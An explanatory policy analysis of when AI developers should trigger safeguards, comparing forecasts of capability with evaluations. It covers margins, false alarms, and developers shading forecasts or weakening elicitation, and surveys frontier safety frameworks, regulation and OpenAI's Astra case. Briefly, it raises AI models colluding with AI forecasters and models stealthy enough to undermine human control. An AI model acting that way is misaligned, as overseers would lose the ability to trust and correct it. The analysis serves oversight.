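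A normal distribution assumes that forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, but recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A forecaster who expected a rise of 6 points over the following year would have been 8 points too low. If 14 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, that error is 0.57 orders of magnitude, which would use up most of a margin of 0.66. The size of the error depends on how the forecaster fits the earlier trend, and *A Rosetta Stone* describes a forecast made in September 2024 as only slightly too low.

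Forecasters can watch for such breaks, but this produces more false alarms. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone*, a statistical test detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months when the data were moderately noisy. When the rate had not changed, the test still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

Developers do not know exactly which test score indicates danger, so both triggers need more margin than the formulas give. Suppose this uncertainty has a standard error of 0.30. The developer must then add z times 0.30 to the evaluation buffer. The forecast trigger needs less extra margin, because the threshold error and the forecast error are independent and partly offset each other. The break-even forecast error rises from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 8.4, so uncertainty about the threshold favours forecasts in this calculation.

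### Misses and false alarms

The value of z should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. A miss lets a model cross the threshold without safeguards, and a false alarm stops a run that would have stayed below it. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, going ahead has a higher expected harm than stopping once the probability of crossing is above 1 / (1 + r). A 5 percent limit is therefore right for someone who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

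Economists use the same reasoning to decide when to warn of a financial crisis. Sarlin and von Schweinitz discuss setting the alarm at a probability of 1 − μ in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, where μ is the weight policymakers give to catching crises. With a weight of 0.95, the alarm goes off when the probability of a crisis reaches 5 percent. The usual alternative is to choose the alarm level that would have worked best on past crises. AI developers can hardly do that with so few confirmed crossings to learn from, so they have to start from how bad a missed crossing would be compared with a false alarm.

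| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Acceptable chance of a miss | z | Break-even forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 20x |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 4.7x |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 3.0x |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.3x |

As misses become more harmful, the forecast margin grows while the evaluation buffer stays the same, because the buffer already covers the worst case. For the most serious dangers, this favours tests, as long as the developer can run them before any harm occurs. The larger margin also depends more on the assumption of a normal distribution. A forecaster would need thousands of past forecasts to check whether a claimed 0.1 percent chance was accurate, and nobody has that many for frontier models.

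Small risks also add up. If five runs each have a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 23 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a similar calculation for a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap each company's existential risk at a level such as 1 percent a month. At a steady 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe within a year is about 11 percent. A regulator that cares about total risk must therefore account for the expected number of runs when it sets z.

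How bad a false alarm is depends partly on what the developer can learn while it waits. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that is scaling up a technology without knowing whether it is beneficial or harmful. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting. It cannot reverse the scaling, so holding back for a while preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The model does not yield a value for z, but it implies that a false alarm is less bad when a short delay would bring useful evidence, such as the results of a trial that is nearly finished. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting can give people time to reduce the harm.

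### The triggers as binding rules

Outsiders can enforce a rule only if they can tell whether a developer has followed it. Gan compared what a regulator would have to observe under several proposals for slowing AI development. To enforce a complete pause, the regulator must confirm that nobody is using computing power to train or improve models. To enforce a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, it must know how large the risk is, which Gan's comparison leaves to third-party assessors to judge.

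A forecast trigger, like the risk limit, is hard to check. A regulator can confirm that the developer recorded its forecast on time and used as much compute as it had planned, but it cannot measure the predicted capability of a model that does not exist yet. An evaluation trigger is easier to check. The regulator can audit raw compute and confirm that the tests took place, and with access to the model it can repeat them. Effective compute is harder to verify because it depends on training methods that developers keep secret.

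#### Shading a forecast

A developer that wants to go ahead with a run can deliberately lower its forecast. If it lowers each forecast by half a standard error, the chance of a miss for a run at the limit rises from 5 to about 13 percent. An outsider who compared forecasts with results would need about 16 completed runs before the average error was two of its own standard errors from zero, and a developer may take years to complete that many large runs.

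The developer can also exaggerate its accuracy. If it reports an s of 0.3 when the true figure is 0.4, its margin will be too small and the chance of a miss will be about 11 percent. It may do this unintentionally by leaving out the chance that the trend breaks.

Abaluck proposes having independent AI systems make the forecasts. To stop a company's models from colluding with these forecasters, the regulator would use several systems of different origins and keep the company from knowing which ones. The forecasters would release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. This would protect trade secrets, but the public and rival companies could not check the reasoning behind a decision to stop a run.

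#### Shading a test

A developer can lower a model's test results by putting less effort into elicitation, for example by using a small token budget or an old scaffold. If this makes the model look like one with half its effective compute, it uses up 0.30 of the buffer. The developer can also underestimate the gain from a new training method, which delays the due date of the next test.

An outsider with access to the model can often expose weak elicitation within weeks by getting a better score. To expose a slanted forecast, the same outsider has to wait until the developer has trained the model, and by then the developer has already used the forecast.

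#### Rules that allow for what the developer knows

Developers will usually know more about their models than a regulator does, whichever trigger the regulator chooses. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm has privately learned. This rule caps how far the technology may advance in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as it receives new information.

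The proof assumes the firm is more willing to gamble than society, either because others bear some of the harm or because the firm captures extra gains. If such a firm goes slower than the cap, society benefits from its caution too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the firm from going too fast, which it can do without knowing what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also showed that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only rule that both provides the same guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to replace it partway through.

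An evaluation trigger works almost like a speed limit if the developer must pause at the end of each interval until an outsider has tested the model. The developer can then grow its model only fourfold per round, and the outsider's results determine whether it may continue. A forecast trigger can also act as a cap, but only if the regulator makes the forecast from its own information. Both conclusions depend on the regulator being able to observe how far the technology has advanced, which is difficult when progress is measured in effective compute.

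#### The burden of proof

Under a plain evaluation trigger, training continues until a test gives a warning, so the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects danger. A large buffer moves some of that burden to the developer. Under a forecast trigger, who bears the burden depends on z. With z at zero, the developer may train if the model is slightly more likely than not to stay below the threshold. With z at 1.645, the developer must show a 95 percent chance that the model will stay below it, and any uncertainty in the forecast counts against the developer.

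A developer can reduce its burden under an evaluation trigger by testing more often or pausing during tests, and outsiders can see whether it does. To reduce its burden under a forecast trigger, it has to show that its forecasts are accurate. A regulator could assign every developer the same large s at first and lower it for those with a good record. In the example, a starting value of 0.67 would make the forecast trigger exactly as strict as the evaluation trigger, and a developer that later demonstrated an error of 0.4 could cut its margin from 1.10 to 0.66, plus e. This would take time, because even after ten completed runs the estimate of s would be uncertain by roughly a fifth.

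## Policies that use forecasts to prepare and evaluations to decide

A developer can use different triggers for different decisions. Starting work on a safeguard too early wastes some money and staff time, while halting a large training run unnecessarily can cost far more. A forecast may therefore justify starting the work even if it is too weak to justify stopping the run. The leading developers' policies now combine forecasts and tests in roughly this way, though few specify exactly what the developer must do in response to a forecast.

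### The combined design

The developer first forecasts a range of dates when one of its models might reach a threshold, and uses the early end of that range to decide when to start work on the safeguards. Suppose it expects a model to reach the threshold in 24 months, thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this happening within 15 months, and needs 18 months to secure its weights. Then it should start immediately. Even if it does, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is about a 20 percent chance that a model will reach the threshold before the weights are secure.

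The rule for weighing misses against false alarms applies here too, but the consequences of each error are different. If being caught without a safeguard is 99 times as bad as building it too early, the developer should start work once the chance of needing it within the lead time passes 1 percent. The same developer might reasonably let a training run continue at a much higher probability, because stopping the run is a much greater loss than building a safeguard early.

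The developer also uses the forecast to schedule a full evaluation, with experts and serious efforts to elicit the model's capabilities, shortly before the earliest point at which the model could plausibly reach the threshold. Until then, the developer runs cheap automated tests and compares the scores with the forecast. If a model scores well above the forecast, the developer brings the full evaluation forward. The results of the full evaluation determine whether training continues and whether the developer may release the model.

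A forecast that is too early does little harm in this design, since the developer only finishes a safeguard or runs a test sooner than necessary. A forecast that is too late does more harm, because the developer loses months it should have spent building the safeguard, even if the quick tests reveal the danger in time to stop the run. If elicitation is weak, the scores behind the forecast, the quick tests and often the full evaluation may all be too low.

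### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. These developers cannot justify months of expert testing for every model, so they start with cheap benchmarks and run thorough evaluations only on models that score well.

The developer fills in two sets of limits on benchmark scores. One set covers general abilities such as mathematics and programming, and in METR's example these limits are below the scores of the best models of early 2024. The other covers skills related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research, and its limits are well below the scores of human experts. If a model reaches any limit, or the developer has given it special training on chemical or biological data, the stricter half of the policy takes effect at once.

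The developer also fits scaling laws to its results and forecasts how much training compute a model would need to exceed the scores. It shares these forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months, and with its chief executive and staff so that they can prepare.

BioLP-Bench tests how well a model understands laboratory protocols. METR lists scores of 38.4 percent for the average expert and 20 percent for GPT-4o. Suppose, for example, that a developer sets its own limit at 20 percent. Its last two models scored 8 and 13 percent, and the second used four times the compute of the first. If scores follow the S-shaped curve used earlier for the hacking example, the next model would reach 20 percent with about 3.7 times the second model's compute.

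If the developer plans a 100-day run that ends at 10 times that compute, the model will reach the limit on about day 37. The slope of the curve is uncertain because it comes from only two models. If a fourfold increase in compute adds between 0.4 and 0.7 to the log-odds, the model could reach the limit anytime from day 28 to day 60. This range is a poor basis for cancelling the run but good enough for scheduling tests. The developer can repeat the benchmark every few days from day 25, and it knows before training starts that it will probably need the stricter measures within two months.

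#### The stricter measures

Once a model exceeds any of the scores, the developer must evaluate it thoroughly. The developer repeats the evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Testers look for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do, then try to get the model to do them, with as much effort as a malicious person with the weights might make. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the capability.

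The developer must also write what METR calls a "pre-scaleup safety case", an argument based on test results and scaling laws about how much further it can scale up before a model needs safeguards that are not in place. An outside organisation must approve the safety case, and the developer may not train beyond the approved limit. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

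This lets a forecast constrain training without requiring anyone to trust it very far ahead. A developer with uncertain forecasts can still train, but only a little further before it has to test again. The arrangement resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo analysed, with the outside organisation acting as the regulator.

METR warned that the template's stricter measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers, and it left most of the numbers blank, so a careless developer could fill in lenient ones. METR's example also uses the best models of early 2024 as its reference point. Many small, freely downloadable models now beat those, so a developer that kept the example would move past the less demanding stage almost immediately. The developer could raise the limits, but only if it had good evidence that models at the higher level were still harmless.

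### When tests are due

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all dropped fixed intervals of effective compute from their policies.

| Developer | First policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | A report on risks every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
| OpenAI | Every 2x in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough | Before any deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold; sometimes during development |
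| Google | Every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Before the first external release of a new frontier model; checks for large changes in later versions |

Anthropic made the change in two steps. Version 2 of its policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but allowed six months between tests instead of three. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Its review of the first year partly supports this, since some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

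Version 3 removed the fourfold rule in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report gives test results, describes the safeguards and explains whether the models' benefits justify the risks. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

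The new schedule may not be much slower than the old one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows 3.2-fold in six months, so the six-month deadline for a report arrives slightly sooner than a fourfold rule would have required a test. At 30-fold annual growth, the deadline arrives after a 5.5-fold increase. The rule's coverage changed more. Anthropic's first policy required tests during training, while the reports have to cover only models that the public or Anthropic's staff are using. A thief could therefore steal a powerful checkpoint that nobody had started to use before Anthropic had to report on it.

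OpenAI ties its testing schedule to its releases. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires automated tests of every covered model before deployment. OpenAI decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can ask for more evidence from a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI wanted tests that it could run often, because reasoning methods now let it improve models with less training than before. A rule based on training compute could easily miss such improvements, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed.

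Google also ties its testing to releases. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally, except for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. After further fine-tuning or similar training, Google checks the new version's size, type and benchmark scores to see whether it has changed enough to need another full assessment. Google may test more often if models are improving faster than its safety buffer allows for.

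#### The complaint about looser schedules

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored developers' policies against criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries and gave them low marks for evaluation frequency. Anthropic's version 3 and Google's version 3.1 came later, and neither added a fixed interval for tests.

The complaint is partly that outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has tested "as appropriate", the phrase Google uses for assessments during development. They can check whether it has tested after a fourfold increase, at least if they have access to its compute records.

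Anthropic's answer about rushed tests is a good reason to allow six months instead of three for a thorough evaluation, but it doesn't justify leaving out automated tests at fixed intervals during training, which take little staff time once built. METR's template, written for small developers, includes both kinds of test, and a large company could run both more easily.

A fixed interval between evaluations can also be falsely reassuring, because a company can meet every deadline with weak tests. A high score for frequency on its own is therefore weak evidence of how soon the company would notice a dangerous model.

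### What the forecasts are for

When Anthropic lengthened its interval in 2024, it also dropped the sixfold buffer. In version 2, it instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance on the same tests. Anthropic thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic had already found the old buffer hard to apply. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold margin, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. Anthropic had chosen tests over forecasts in 2023, but found that it needed better forecasts to set its warning levels properly.

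In version 3.4, a prediction can be enough to reach a threshold. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if it observed or *expected* AI progress at double the usual rate, provided that automation was a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined increase of 9 times, so two years of progress in one would be an increase of about 81 times. Anthropic still uses effective compute to describe how fast AI is improving, but no longer to decide when to test. It has revised the automated research threshold twice since February and admitted that the threshold is difficult to apply.

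OpenAI's framework gives forecasts a clearer role in preparation. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before formally deciding whether the model has crossed it. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it picks a checkpoint to test before release. The full text also keeps part of the 2023 forecast clause by requiring extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level. OpenAI still does not say how probable the predicted outcome must be or who should make the forecast.

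Google uses forecasts to set its warning levels. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. Below each one, Google sets an "alert threshold", low enough that a model that hasn't reached it at one assessment should not reach the critical level before the next.

To place the alert correctly, Google has to predict how much models will improve before the next assessment. Under its first policy, Google aimed for a fixed sixfold interval and could plan around it. Now the date of the next assessment depends partly on when Google releases a new model or finishes more training, so Google has to predict improvement over a period of uncertain length. A careful developer would therefore set the alert lower.

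Version 3.1 also introduced two "tracked capability levels", which mark significant but less than severe risks. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches either level needs a risk assessment and possibly new safeguards. These levels could serve as early warnings of the critical ones, although Google defined them by the amount of harm and did not claim that models will always reach them before the critical levels.

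### What a warning requires

A forecast or an alarming test score protects people only if the developer then does something. In Anthropic's current policy, the firm promises to delay are narrow. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which involve models capable enough to meet its threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
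- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor is careless. Both also require Anthropic to judge what other companies have built or will soon build, which is harder than forecasting its own models. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but it does not promise to.

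Its defence is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against preparing early, since building better security does not require a company to fall far behind.

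Anthropic prepares by publishing a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and grading its own progress against them. By April 2026, it had met two of these goals by launching several ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A newly launched security project is still far from providing security, and the roadmap does not require Anthropic to hold back a model if a project fails.

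OpenAI's written policy sets stricter consequences. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and effective safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company's leaders make the decisions and can reject the advisory group's recommendations, but the board can overrule the leaders.

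OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI therefore cannot relax its requirements merely because it expects a competitor to develop or release such a model.

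When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold instead. As under Anthropic's first policy, the company itself decides whether an alert was a false alarm, even though it wants to continue.

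In its first framework, Google said it would pause, or otherwise keep a model below the threshold, if the safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.1, once a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google needs adequate security before developing it further and safeguards against misuse before releasing it externally. Google may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific measures, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Waiting is reasonable for a classifier, which engineers can adapt fairly quickly to an existing model, but it would be a mistake for weight security that takes a year or more to build. Google itself recommends security level 4 on RAND's scale for models that can fully automate AI research.

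### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The developers wrote these rules for themselves and can change them. The European Union and California have put some of the same ideas into official texts.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed it. Its safety chapter comes closer to the combined design than any of the three companies' own policies:

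- Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.
- They set "trigger points" for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. They may base these on time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures.
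- They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must act to prevent this before they proceed.

The Code allows compute intervals but does not require them. A developer could choose a fourfold rule, a monthly test or a test after each training stage, as long as it justified the choice. The timeline estimates have no automatic consequence. A developer that expects to reach the next tier in six months does not have to stop, but it would struggle to explain to a regulator why it had not begun to prepare.

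In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of how it meets the Code and the Californian law. The framework sorts risks into three tiers and describes automated tests before deployment, backed by expert review. Its chapter on risk assessment gives no date for reaching the next tier and no fixed interval for tests, though the EU's regulators may see more than the public does. The top tier for hacking uses the same definition as OpenAI's Critical level. Less than three months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level in Astra. A published estimate from May would have let outsiders check whether the company had expected this.

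California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less foresight. It does not require forecasts, and it lets each developer decide when to run tests. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

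SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But it holds developers only to the framework they publish under the law, and it doesn't make a vague schedule in that framework more specific. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document, so breaking a promise in its main policy would not necessarily break the law.

### Two warnings at OpenAI

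OpenAI has used a forecast to prepare at least once. In June 2025 it warned that its coming models were likely to reach the High level in biology, and it set out plans to strengthen its safeguards, expand its tests, work with outside experts and add security controls.

The following month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards in place at launch. It treated the系统 as High as a precaution, although it did not have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since described this as a general practice in its governance framework, which says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

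Later tests have not settled whether the June forecast was right. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included OpenAI models but was too small to be conclusive. OpenAI did correctly predict that it would soon be unable to show that its models were below the threshold, and that prediction was enough for deciding when to have safeguards ready. This inability marks the start of what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

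The forecasting task was also easy because the forecast covered only a short period ahead, and the most important safeguards against misuse by customers, such as monitoring and filters, did not have to be ready until release.

Cybersecurity was harder to prepare for. In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company would use several layers of safeguards and set up a council of experienced cyber defenders to advise it. This was sensible preparation for the High level, but eight months later OpenAI was dealing with a model that might be Critical, a level that requires safeguards during development.

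The 2025 framework had left this for later. OpenAI wrote then that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, which it planned to revise. It was therefore still working out part of its response after tests had suggested that the condition for that response might already be met.

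OpenAI's tests did at least lead it to tighten security before it was certain that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet it, which none of the company's earlier models had done. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before tightening security, it would have worked with Astra under the old rules for another 25 days.

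OpenAI has since moved towards requiring an argument for safety before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This is close to METR's pre-scaleup safety case, and it covers the kind of training that a compute interval measures worst. OpenAI was still writing the rules. It regards full safety cases as a long-term aim because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes interim precautions for each stage. Models stay in isolated environments during research, and OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff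 use them.
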